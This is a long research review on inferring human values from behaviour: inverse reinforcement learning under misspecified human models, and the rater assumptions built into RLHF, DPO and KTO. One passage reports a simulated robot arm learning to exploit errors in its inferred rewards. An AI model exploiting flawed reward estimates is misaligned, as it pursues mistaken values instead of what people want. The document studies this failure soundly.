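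The same method can cope with people who consistently do the wrong thing. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal, but the demonstrations showed it circling a point on the opposite side of the workspace. Arms trained by methods that imitated the demonstrations or assumed they were competent ended up further from the goal than they started. On a scale where 1 means being at the goal throughout, the new method scored 0.93 after training on 1,280 tasks with known rewards, compared with 0.96 for an arm trained on the true rewards. With only 80 tasks and few reward labels for each, the new method's score fell to 0.50. Known rewards made it possible to learn the correct explanation for the demonstrations, which an assumption of near-optimal planning would have ruled out.

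The method depends on those known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, its estimate approaches the average true reward among training cases with the same behaviour. Suppose it trains on 1,000 canteen diners who all choose cake 80% of the time. If 800 of them value salad more by 0.61 and 200 value cake more by 1.39, it will infer that a new diner with the same habits values salad more by 0.21. If instead 200 value salad more and 800 value cake more, by the same amounts, it will infer that the new diner values cake more by 0.99. Somebody must first find out what the 1,000 diners really value, and new diners must resemble them.

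Another drawback of leaving out the planner is that the system no longer contains a model of the human. It can estimate what someone wants, but no separate part shows how the person goes wrong or predicts what they will do next. In the robot experiments, when the labelled examples did not cover every situation the arm could reach, the system sometimes inferred high rewards in the wrong places, and the arm learned to exploit those errors.

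### Tests with real people

All these results come from simulated people, whose true rewards researchers can look up. Schwarzer and colleagues cite several studies that used real people's behaviour in tasks with known rewards, but those studies estimated parameters of a human model chosen in advance, such as the β of Boltzmann rationality or someone's beliefs about what their actions do. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* includes a user study of this kind alongside its simulations, and found that fitting β to people's actual feedback led to better reward learning than using a default value. This is useful evidence for learning a single parameter about a person, but a learned planner has thousands of parameters.

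Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made a more ambitious attempt in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward function and several policies that look different distances ahead. On the pedestrian task, these policies counted rewards over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and used a learned estimate for later rewards. Another network learned how much weight to give each policy in each situation. The method is a hybrid because the researchers built in limited foresight but let the network learn where it applies.

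Kim and colleagues measured how often each method's most probable action was the one the person took, on roads and traffic scenarios it had not trained on:

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| IRL with learned, varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly helped IRL, but behaviour cloning still predicted best. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision predicted equally well. This is a smaller version of the pattern in the grids, where the methods that recovered the most reward did not make the most accurate predictions.

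With real people, nobody could check the rewards in the same way. Kim and colleagues compared their inferred rewards with those from standard IRL and found average correlations of about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway. This agreement is some evidence that the methods are stable, but both could share the same error. The inferred depth of planning was also related to questionnaire scores for anxiety and impulsiveness, so it may measure something real about the participants. However, these links were fairly weak, and the one with anxiety was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for participants' task scores.

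As of October 2026, researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they trained a network to learn from scratch how real people plan, then checked the inferred rewards against what those people wanted. Games allow a partial check because their designers know how players earn points. Even in a game, a participant who waits at an empty road may have misjudged the traffic, or may care less about the points than the designers assumed.

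## How much a wrong human model distorts the inferred values

Every human model will be somewhat wrong, whether researchers write it down or a network learns it. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values, a rough model of either kind will do. But if small errors can ruin the inference, improving the model may not help much, because some error will always remain.

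Suppose a person can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 in two steps. They multiply the value of a reward by 0.5 for each step of delay, so the later reward is worth 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 to them, and they take the 1. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would infer that the later reward, x, satisfies x × 0.9² ≤ 1, so it is at most about 1.23. If an AI system used this estimate to choose between giving the person a reward of 2 and giving them the later reward immediately, it would choose the 2, and the person would get 2 instead of 3.

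A smaller error does less damage here. An observer who assumes 0.6 concludes that the later reward is at most 2.78, just below the true value of 3. One who assumes 0.4 concludes that it is at most 6.25, which is true but not very informative. Researchers disagree about whether the damage generally grows this gradually.

### Errors that the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors in the usual human models are tolerable. They consider a learner with unlimited data that observes the policy the person's real planner produces from the true reward function. The learner then looks for a reward function from which its assumed planner would produce the same policy. The assumed planner is robust to the error if every reward function the learner could settle on is close enough to the true one.

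We can judge how close an inferred reward function is to the true one by two standards. The looser one requires both functions to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy isn't available.

Skalse and Abate apply both standards to optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Maximum causal entropy assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for the randomness of their choices, and therefore value keeping their options open.

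| Assumed model | Finds the best policies if | Finds the whole ranking if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | the person really is optimal | never |
| Boltzmann rationality | the person chooses the best actions most often | only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | only the size of the bonus is wrong, and in some cases that are hard to describe | only the size of the bonus is wrong |

Optimality is a fragile assumption because an optimal policy shows only the best action in each situation. Boltzmann rationality is much less fragile. Suppose a canteen diner values soup at 3, cake at 2 and salad at 1. Because the cake is at the back of the counter, they choose soup 50% of the time, salad 30% and cake 20%. A Boltzmann model correctly infers that soup is best. It wrongly ranks salad above cake, but this does no harm until the soup runs out. The model fails more seriously for the diner who gives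 in to cake at 80% of lunches, because that diner usually chooses what they value less.

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards without changing their order. Villin and colleagues make the same point about a wrong noise level and find that the loss grows with the square of the mismatch.

This tolerance assumes that the person is equally noisy in every situation. Suppose someone picks the better of two sandwiches 90% of the time, and the better of two pensions equally often. A system that assumes β = 1 for both choices will infer a value gap of about 2.2 for each. If pensions are confusing enough that their β is really 0.1, the true pension gap is about 22, and the system will underestimate it tenfold when it trades pensions off against sandwiches.

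*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) reports simulations in which a system watches someone who is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. A wrong assumption about the distribution of the noise left a lasting error, while the harm from misjudging how uncertain the learner was at the start was greatest early on and generally faded over 2,000 rounds.

### Discounting and beliefs about the world

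None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about how the person expects the world to work, because some rewards cancel out for a person with one discount factor but not for a person with another.

Suppose a room gives a person a reward of 90 on entering, −10 for each further step they stay and −100 on leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, a one-step visit is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, and any longer visit is also worth 0. An observer who assumes 0.9 therefore cannot tell whether the person has these rewards or doesn't care about the room at all. If the observer settles on these rewards but the person's discount factor is really 0.91, a system that plans for the person with the correct factor will value a one-step visit at 90 − 0.91 × 100 = −1 and avoid the room. If the rewards are a thousand times larger, that value becomes −1,000, which could outweigh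 everything the person really wants.

Beliefs about the world cause the same problem. Someone crossing an icy bridge might get a reward of 5 for crossing safely and a penalty of 95 for slipping. These cancel out on average if the chance of slipping is 5%, but not if it is 6%.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected small errors in the human model to be mostly harmless. They presumed that if the assumed discount factor was close to the true one, the inferred reward function would lead to similar policies. Their next paper showed that a close discount factor does not guarantee similar policies.

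Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two reward functions are. They remove from each function everything that cannot affect how it ranks policies, such as a constant added to every reward, then scale what remains to a standard size. The distance between the results ranges from 0, when both functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

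Suppose soup, salad and cake are worth 2, 1 and 0. Doubling all three values gives a distance of 0, and reversing them gives a distance of 1. Swapping the values of soup and salad gives a distance of 0.5.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The same holds for a wrong assumption about how the world works. They note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so the assumed factor will nearly always be wrong.

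These results concern what can be guaranteed. The person's behaviour doesn't force the learner to choose the strange rewards for the room, and a learner biased towards simple reward functions would probably not choose them. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward function is likely to be simple and the learner looks for a simple one, the model only has to be robust among simple reward functions for the inference to be reliable with high probability.

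### People who are almost indifferent

The 2024 paper also shows, more generally, that two people can behave almost identically while their reward functions are nearly opposite. This holds in every human model where a small change in rewards causes only a small change in behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality.

A small error in the human model can badly distort the inferred values when people have only a slight preference. With β = 1, a diner who values cake more than salad by 0.01 chooses cake 50.25% of the time, and one who values salad more by 0.01 chooses cake 49.75% of the time. If the human model is wrong by half a percentage point, one diner could be mistaken for the other. On Skalse and Abate's scale, that mistake is the largest possible error, a distance of 1.

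However, a diner who gets the wrong dish loses only 0.01. The distance does not reflect how small this loss is, because it scales both reward functions to the same size before comparing them. The result is therefore less alarming for everyday help than it sounds. It matters more if a system acts on the inferred preference at a larger scale, such as by choosing one dish for ten thousand people who all slightly prefer the other.

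### When the damage stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion, but they first showed that a human model can predict a person almost perfectly and still lead to a disastrous inference about that person's values.

Suppose someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and an observer wants to know whether they prefer high or low settings. They choose 0.8, which suggests that they prefer high ones. But suppose a quirk makes people who want the lowest settings a billion times more likely than the standard model predicts to land in a window one trillionth wide around 0.8. The quirk affects only about one in a thousand of their choices, so the standard model is nearly right about these people. Yet an observer who knows about the quirk would have overwhelming evidence from a setting of 0.8 that the person wants low settings.

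Hong and colleagues prove that for any set of observations in a task with continuous actions, some quirk like this can keep the error in the human model arbitrarily small while making the squared error in the inferred reward more than half its maximum possible value. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that the observer saw.

They then looked for a condition that excludes such quirks. Roughly, making an option more valuable must never make the person less inclined to choose it. This sounds like common sense, although Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it. If the condition holds, and one reward function fits the data best, then on average over possible datasets

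(reward error)² ≤ (2 / c) · model error

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted choice probabilities are from the real ones. Hong and colleagues average it over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the person's choices narrow down the possible rewards.

The canteen example meets the condition, and it shows what the bound does and does not promise. Suppose the diner chooses cake at 80% of lunches because of some pull towards cake, and the observer assumes there is none:

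| Strength of the pull | True value gap | Inferred value gap | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.39 | 0.003 |
| 2 | −0.61 | 1.39 | 0.42 |

A weak pull causes a small error, and the system still orders the right dish, but a strong one reverses the inferred preference. The bound holds in both cases because it only limits the reward error relative to the model error.

The bound can also be very loose. With β = 1 and possible value gaps between −3 and 3, the factor 2 / c is at least 44. If the gaps can range from −6 to 6, it is more than 800, because near-certain choices reveal little about how large a preference is. Hong and colleagues also give a formula for how large the model error can be when a person discounts the future too steeply. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows an error of about 7, whereas an error of 0.42 was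 enough to reverse the preference in the canteen. The theory therefore gives a reason to keep improving human models, but not a way to tell when a model is good enough.

### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues' experimental results were more reassuring than the bound. In three small grids, simulated people could walk to a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Some underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew with the model error, but less than proportionally.

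The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's location from the flights of simulated pilots, some of whom misjudged the engines' power or were still learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing the game and trained a network to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then tested human models that mixed a near-optimal pilot with the imitation network in different proportions. The closer the model was to the imitation network, the more accurately the system inferred the pad's location.

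This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The system had to infer only one number, and the researchers treated the imitation network as the true human planner, so every model in the series was a partly correct version of it. A model written by psychologists or learned from other people could be wrong in a completely different way.

### How both results can be true

Skalse and Abate look for a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, so a single counterexample rules it out. Hong and colleagues instead look at the average error across datasets for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with their rewards.

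The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny when preferences are opposite and huge when they are the same. It is only 0.02² = 0.0004 for the two nearly indifferent diners, whose preferences are opposite, but 81 for two diners who both prefer cake, one by 1 and the other by 10. Skalse and Abate's own measure exaggerates the difference between the nearly indifferent diners, treating it as a severe error. Neither measure directly shows how much a system that acts on the inferred values would harm a person.

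The most important difference is which reward functions each analysis allows. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits the data best, which excludes the alternatives that cause trouble in the room example. In their experiments, the reward function had only one unknown number, so it could not include rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate criticise the assumption of a single best fit because it fails in most real cases, but they agree that restricting the possible reward functions can remove some of their bad cases. For example, if a reward function rewards only one event, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because it doesn't change which policies are best. But a restriction helps only if the true reward function satisfies it, and human values are unlikely to depend on only one event.

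Later work has extended the hopeful approach to systems that learn from people's comparisons between outcomes. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a system that cannot observe everything and has a slightly wrong model of how the world changes. It shows how the system's false beliefs cause errors in the learned reward, separate from the error caused by too little data.

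### When biases reveal more than good planning

A biased person may even be easier to understand than a rational one. In the discounting example, someone who discounts by 0.5 takes 1 now if the later reward is 3, but waits if it is 5, because 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. A perfectly patient person waits in both cases. An observer who knows the discount factors can therefore distinguish a reward of 3 from a reward of 5 by watching the impatient person, but not by watching the patient one. (The patient person is more useful for distinguishing 0.5 from 3, so impatience does not always help.)

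Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how often an observer learns more from a biased person than from a rational one. They simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew each person's bias and its exact strength. With 30 observed steps, the observer learned more from the biased person at one or more strengths of every bias type except the one modelled on prospect theory.

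The same effect appeared in a driving simulation. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences were. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. With four possible sets of preferences to choose from, the observer typically gave the true set a probability of about 50% after watching the short-sighted drivers, but only about 25%, the same as guessing, after watching the far-sighted ones.

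This advantage depends on a correct human model. When the observer assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes ended up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored their behaviour. Suppose a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby, unaware of a large one further away. An observer using a Boltzmann model would conclude that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one, and would become more confident with more observations. An observer that ignored the behaviour would remain uncertain.

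The model did not have to be exact, however. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was also better than assuming none, both when the person looked a fixed number of steps ahead and the observer assumed a low discount factor, and when these were reversed. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's result on discount factors, because Chan and colleagues measured average performance over a short list of reward functions.

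These tests used only simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that real people would be hard to use because researchers would need to establish what a person wants before checking an inference about it, and they might establish this with the same mistaken assumptions about bias that they are trying to test.

### Measuring the right kind of accuracy

The model error in Hong and colleagues' bound depends on how accurately a model predicts a person's choices when given what the person really wants. This differs from average predictive accuracy, the usual measure of a learned model. Psychologists normally fit a model to people's choices and then test whether it predicts more of them, which is an easier test.

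A fitted Boltzmann model predicts exactly how often the tempted diner chooses cake. But given the diner's true value gap of −0.61, the same model predicts cake only 35% of the time instead of 80%. This is the error of 0.42 in the table above, and no test of the fitted predictions would detect it. Centaur's record on psychology experiments is therefore weak evidence that it would be safe to use for inferring values.

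An average can also hide a serious error in a few situations. Suppose one model leaves out a pull of 0.2 in every choice, which gives an average model error of about 0.003. Another is perfect in 99% of choices but leaves out a pull of 2 in the remaining 1%, which gives almost the same average, about 0.004. The second model gets the person's preference backwards in that 1%, so the first is much safer if those choices are about smoking or debt.

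Researchers can reduce this problem by testing models separately on the decisions where mistakes would do the most harm. They also need to cover situations that people rarely reach, because an AI system may take people into them. The method of Schwarzer and colleagues has an advantage here because its training can include the rewards of situations that nobody in the recorded behaviour visited.

Learning human behaviour with more data and larger networks solves only part of the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of misspecification. In the first, the network is not flexible enough to represent people's behaviour, and a better network can fix this. In the second, people do not choose in the way the method assumes. The method then still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's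 own, however well the network fits the behaviour.

Chan and colleagues' results give some support to hand-built models, because a theory that identifies the right type of bias is often useful even if its parameters are inaccurate. But the results don't justify treating a fitted discount factor as exact. In the opening example, an observer who considered discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 both possible would conclude that the later reward might be worth as much as 4 or no more than 1.23. A system that uncertain would have a reason to ask the person before giving them the 2.

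The same findings suggest that combined models should take the types of bias from theory and estimate their strengths from data. But the room example shows that even with an almost perfect planner, a system can infer absurd values unless it also has some built-in assumptions about what people are likely to want.

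## What language-model training assumes about people

Developers of language models already combine a learned part with a hand-built one. A neural network learns from data which answers people value, while a one-line formula fixed in advance, Boltzmann rationality, specifies how those values turn into choices.

### The formula inside the reward model

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage known as pretraining. Developers then usually adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores.

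Nobody tells the reward model what the numbers should be. Training adjusts them to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1. If 80% of raters prefer A, the reward model learns a gap of 1.39, as in the canteen example.

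The ideal result of the last stage, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, is

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) · exp(λ · r(answer))

Here P₀ is the probability the language model gave the answer before this stage, and λ sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Resource rationality uses the same equation for people, where P₀ represents a person's habits.

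Some developers do without a separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023. The equation implies that an answer's reward is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied its probability, divided by λ, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Direct preference optimisation puts this expression into the preference formula and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. This simplifies the engineering but keeps the same model of the raters.

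### Raters who favour longer answers

Suppose that when a long answer and a short one are equally good, 70% of raters choose the long one. Length then adds ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 to the log-odds of choosing the long answer. If the short answer is really better by 0.5 on the same scale, 59% of raters still choose the long one, and the reward model treats length as something people value, giving the long answer about 0.35 more reward.

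The next stage amplifies the error. If the language model originally wrote the long answer half the time and λ is 10, it will write that answer 97% of the time after this stage. The trained model hardly ever gives the better answer, even though the raters were close to evenly split.

As with the canteen lunches, neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a different β would correct the error. A researcher could add a term for length to the formula and subtract its effect, but would first have to decide how much of the raters' preference for longer answers is a mistake, since a longer answer may be more complete. Asking raters to compare two answers with identical content, one of them padded, would measure the effect of length alone. Treating that effect as a mistake would still rely on the normative assumption that nobody wants padding.

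### Other accounts of how people judge answers

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced the preference formula with a curve inspired by prospect theory. Raters mark single answers as good or bad instead of comparing two. KTO scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it, and compares this score with a reference point based on the average shift. The curve is S-shaped, so each further gain above the reference point counts for less. With the simplest settings, moving from 0 to 1 above that point adds 0.23 to the answer's value, while moving from 2 to 3 adds 0.07. Developers can also give bad answers more weight than good ones, which imitates loss aversion.

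KTO trains the language model to maximise the value this curve produces. It therefore treats the shape of the curve as part of what people want, whereas a method for correcting biases would treat it as a distortion to remove. KTO also borrows only loosely, since it leaves out probability weighting and uses a different curve from the one Tversky and Kahneman fitted. It was attractive in practice because ratings of single answers are easier to collect than comparisons. It did not displace the older approach, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* still described as standard in 2026.

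Knox and colleagues proposed that when people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, they judge by regret, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. Researchers usually assume instead that people add up the rewards within each clip.

Suppose a car receives a reward of −1 for every step it drives. In one clip it drives three steps towards its destination, and in another it drives three steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the usual model predicts that raters will split evenly. The first car follows the best route, so its regret is 0. The second wastes three steps and needs three more to get back, so its regret is 6. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that more than 99% of raters will prefer the first clip. In experiments by Knox and colleagues, the regret model predicted real people's preferences better than the usual model did.

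The two models make the same prediction for complete answers to a single prompt. Both answers are compared with the same best possible answer, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. Regret matters more when an AI agent works through many steps and the rater sees only some of them.

Researchers, including Hatgis-Kessell and Knox, have also studied ways to influence raters so that their choices follow the assumed formula. This could make the learned rewards more accurate if the influence changes only how raters express their preferences, not the preferences themselves.

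### Giving doubtful choices less weight

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* keeps the standard formula but gives every comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02.

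Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and a fourth chooses the unbiased one. If β is 1 for every choice, the biased answer gets ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more reward than the unbiased one. If a judge instead assigns a β of 0.1 to the first three choices and 0.9 to the fourth, the unbiased answer gets about 1.7 more.

The judge assesses both the question and the rater's answer. In earlier work, Singhal and colleagues lowered β when the whole situation seemed difficult, which also gives less weight to people who get a difficult question right. In the Linda problem, for example, participants read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. A rater who avoids this error provides valuable information for training.

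The experiments used questions like this one, each with a correct answer and an answer that reflects a known bias. The raters were simulated, and they preferred the biased answer in a fixed share of comparisons. The larger test covered 29 biases and 2,900 test questions. Before any of this training, the language model (Mistral 7B) answered 42.4% of them correctly. Afterwards it scored as follows:

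| Biased choices for each unbiased one | Fixed β = 1 | Separate β for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, the model almost always gave the biased answer once most raters preferred it. Adjusting β prevented this, and the model's score on a separate truthfulness test hardly changed.

The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge tended to label the wrong answer as biased, and they reversed its verdicts in those cases. They also chose k and θ using labelled data. The method therefore needs some outside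 information about which choices are mistakes, but much less than a label for every comparison.

An explicit term for a bias can reverse what a choice implies, but lowering β only reduces the choice's influence. If every rater made the same mistake, their choices would still favour the biased answer, however weakly.

The Linda problem is an easy case because logic shows which answer is wrong. No comparable rule determines how long an answer should be or how much reassurance it should contain. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model reinterpret people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and defends the method only for errors that psychologists have long studied.

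### What language models learn about people from text

A judge of this kind relies on whatever the language model learned about human error in training. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. In the spring of 2024, they asked five models to predict people's choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles from choices13k.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a simple rule, which is always to take the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, and GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. (When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys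 would choose, its predictions came closer to what people did.)

Liu and colleagues also tested how models infer preferences from choices, which is the inference that matters for value learning. Someone who takes one sweet instead of two others probably likes it a lot, while someone who takes it instead of a single other sweet may like it only slightly more than the other. The models ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking in an earlier experiment, and at 0.87 when the items were electric shocks.

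The models therefore interpret choices much as people do, and on this task people treat each other as almost perfectly rational. If a system infers the wrong preference because it overlooks a bias, a person checking the inference may overlook the same bias and approve it. People do not always assume rationality, though. The participants who watched Evans and colleagues' simulated agents readily explained a visit to the doughnut shop by temptation. When the choice is between unfamiliar sweets, an observer has no such clue that temptation is involved.

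Most tests of newer models examine what the models themselves choose, which is only indirect evidence of what they expect people to choose. In these tests, reasoning seems to push models towards rational choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports this effect across model families and sizes, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that leading reasoning models choose between gambles almost as a rational maximiser would. But Bini and colleagues (2026) report that more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, though they often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs.

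*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) addresses the question more directly by using language models as stand-ins for human participants. In one experiment, people forecast the next day's demand from past figures. When demand was stable, the best forecast gave the latest change a weight of 0, but people gave it a weight of 0.59. The models also overreacted, though less than people did.

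A model can respond to a prompt in the same direction as people do, but for a different reason. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the prompt suggested a treat as when it suggested a routine purchase. People shift in the same direction, and according to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, they do so because a treat makes them more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes. The study compared the models with a theory and earlier studies, not with people who did the same task, but it suggests that a model used in place of shoppers could predict their choices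 wrongly when prices change.

An explicit human model can help language models infer preferences. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, language models inferred an agent's preferences more accurately when they followed the steps of inverse planning than when they were asked directly for an answer. With this method, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal observer. Even Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, improved substantially when a program carried out the Bayesian calculation for it.

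### Values left over from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it starts with tendencies that did not come from raters. Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward each model assigned to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

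In an earlier study, a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Llama gave its highest scores to "Freedom". The same developer trained both on the same human preferences. The new study found a similar pattern across 54 versions of the question. Models built on Llama gave relatively higher rankings to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". The language models had the same tendencies before preference training.

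Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but never closed. Overcoming most of it seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still showed a gap after 100,000. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed strikingly, although their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

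The formula for people's choices was the same throughout, so it cannot explain these differences. Where the preference data left questions about value open, each network's answers depended on what it had learned in pretraining. Pretraining therefore acts as a structural prior about what people want, and that prior depends on which company's model the developer happened to start from. Both versions are plausible, since many people would answer "love" and many would answer "freedom".

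These tests are limited because Christian and colleagues mostly examined one-word answers, and the reward models they trained themselves were small. In a separate comparison of language models, they found that the difference between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with model size, so using a larger model may not remove it.

### Asking people instead of working backwards from their behaviour

Rohin Shah told Filan in 2020 that he was not at all convinced his own 2019 paper on learning biases would matter for aligning very capable AI, adding, "I would not bet on that." He was fairly confident that a system could not safely learn a reward function from behaviour alone and then maximise it perfectly.

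Shah favoured an AI system that works like a good personal assistant. If asked to design a city, it would read books about it, study earlier planners' work, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person who asked. If that person objected, it would explain its reasons and offer an alternative. Filan suggested that watching people do the task might provide a fifth of the information, and Shah said he was imagining much less.

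An assistant that can ask people what they want is a serious challenge to all three views about human models. It can ask whether someone wants cake or salad instead of inferring the answer from a hundred past lunches. It can also act on a modest understanding of what someone wants and improve it later, so errors in its human model need not be permanent. Language models make such an assistant much more practical than it was in 2020, because they can read widely and discuss a plan in ordinary language.

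Shah said that an AI system would have to account for human bias "at some point". He and Filan discussed someone who eats cake despite caring about their health. Filan objected that the system would also see the person put on a seatbelt, which is good evidence that they want to stay alive. Shah replied that a system that assumes people choose perfectly could explain both facts by concluding that people object to dying in violent accidents but not to dying from the effects of eating cake. If a system makes no allowance for mistakes, more evidence may only make its account of what people want more complicated, without correcting it.

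*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences are the right thing to infer. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty, beauty and health. Someone may prefer one film because it is funnier and another because it is more truthful. A system that learns only which film the person chose has little basis for predicting what they would endorse in a new situation.

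A single number for each option can also hide how hard a choice is. In one of their examples, a person must decide whether to stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to one with material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say which is better, yet not consider them equally good. If such people split evenly, the preference formula gives both options the same reward, as it would for two brands of salt that nobody can tell apart.

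Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then decides. Language models could help with the first stage, because they seem to learn from text roughly how people use words such as "helpful". But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models would be poor models of people on their own, and recommend putting what they learn inside a more structured model of human thought. They favour using resource rationality to model the limits on human thinking, and say this may avoid the problem that many explanations fit the same behaviour. Their proposal is a combined approach, as in the third view, applied to reasons as well as biases.

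They also propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on, instead of maximising its user's preferences. Such standards could, for instance, require the assistant to be honest whatever its raters rewarded. The assistant would then depend less on inferring one person's reward function, but it would still have to work out what its user wants from a particular request and whether the user has made a mistake in asking for it.

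### Answers and corrections also need interpreting

The main reply to Shah's proposal is that answers and corrections are also human behaviour, so what an assistant learns from them depends on its model of how people respond. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the diner wants salad. It asks, and the diner says "salad". If people answer such questions correctly 90% of the time, the probability rises to 93%. But if people who want salad always say so, and 80% of those who want cake also say "salad" because it sounds healthier, the probability rises only to 65%.

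RLHF already asks raters which response is better and interprets their answers with a preference formula, which is a hand-built model of human behaviour. An assistant that learns from conversation has no such formula for interpreting a complaint or a change of mind. It relies instead on a model of people that it learned in training, which nobody wrote down and few people have tested.

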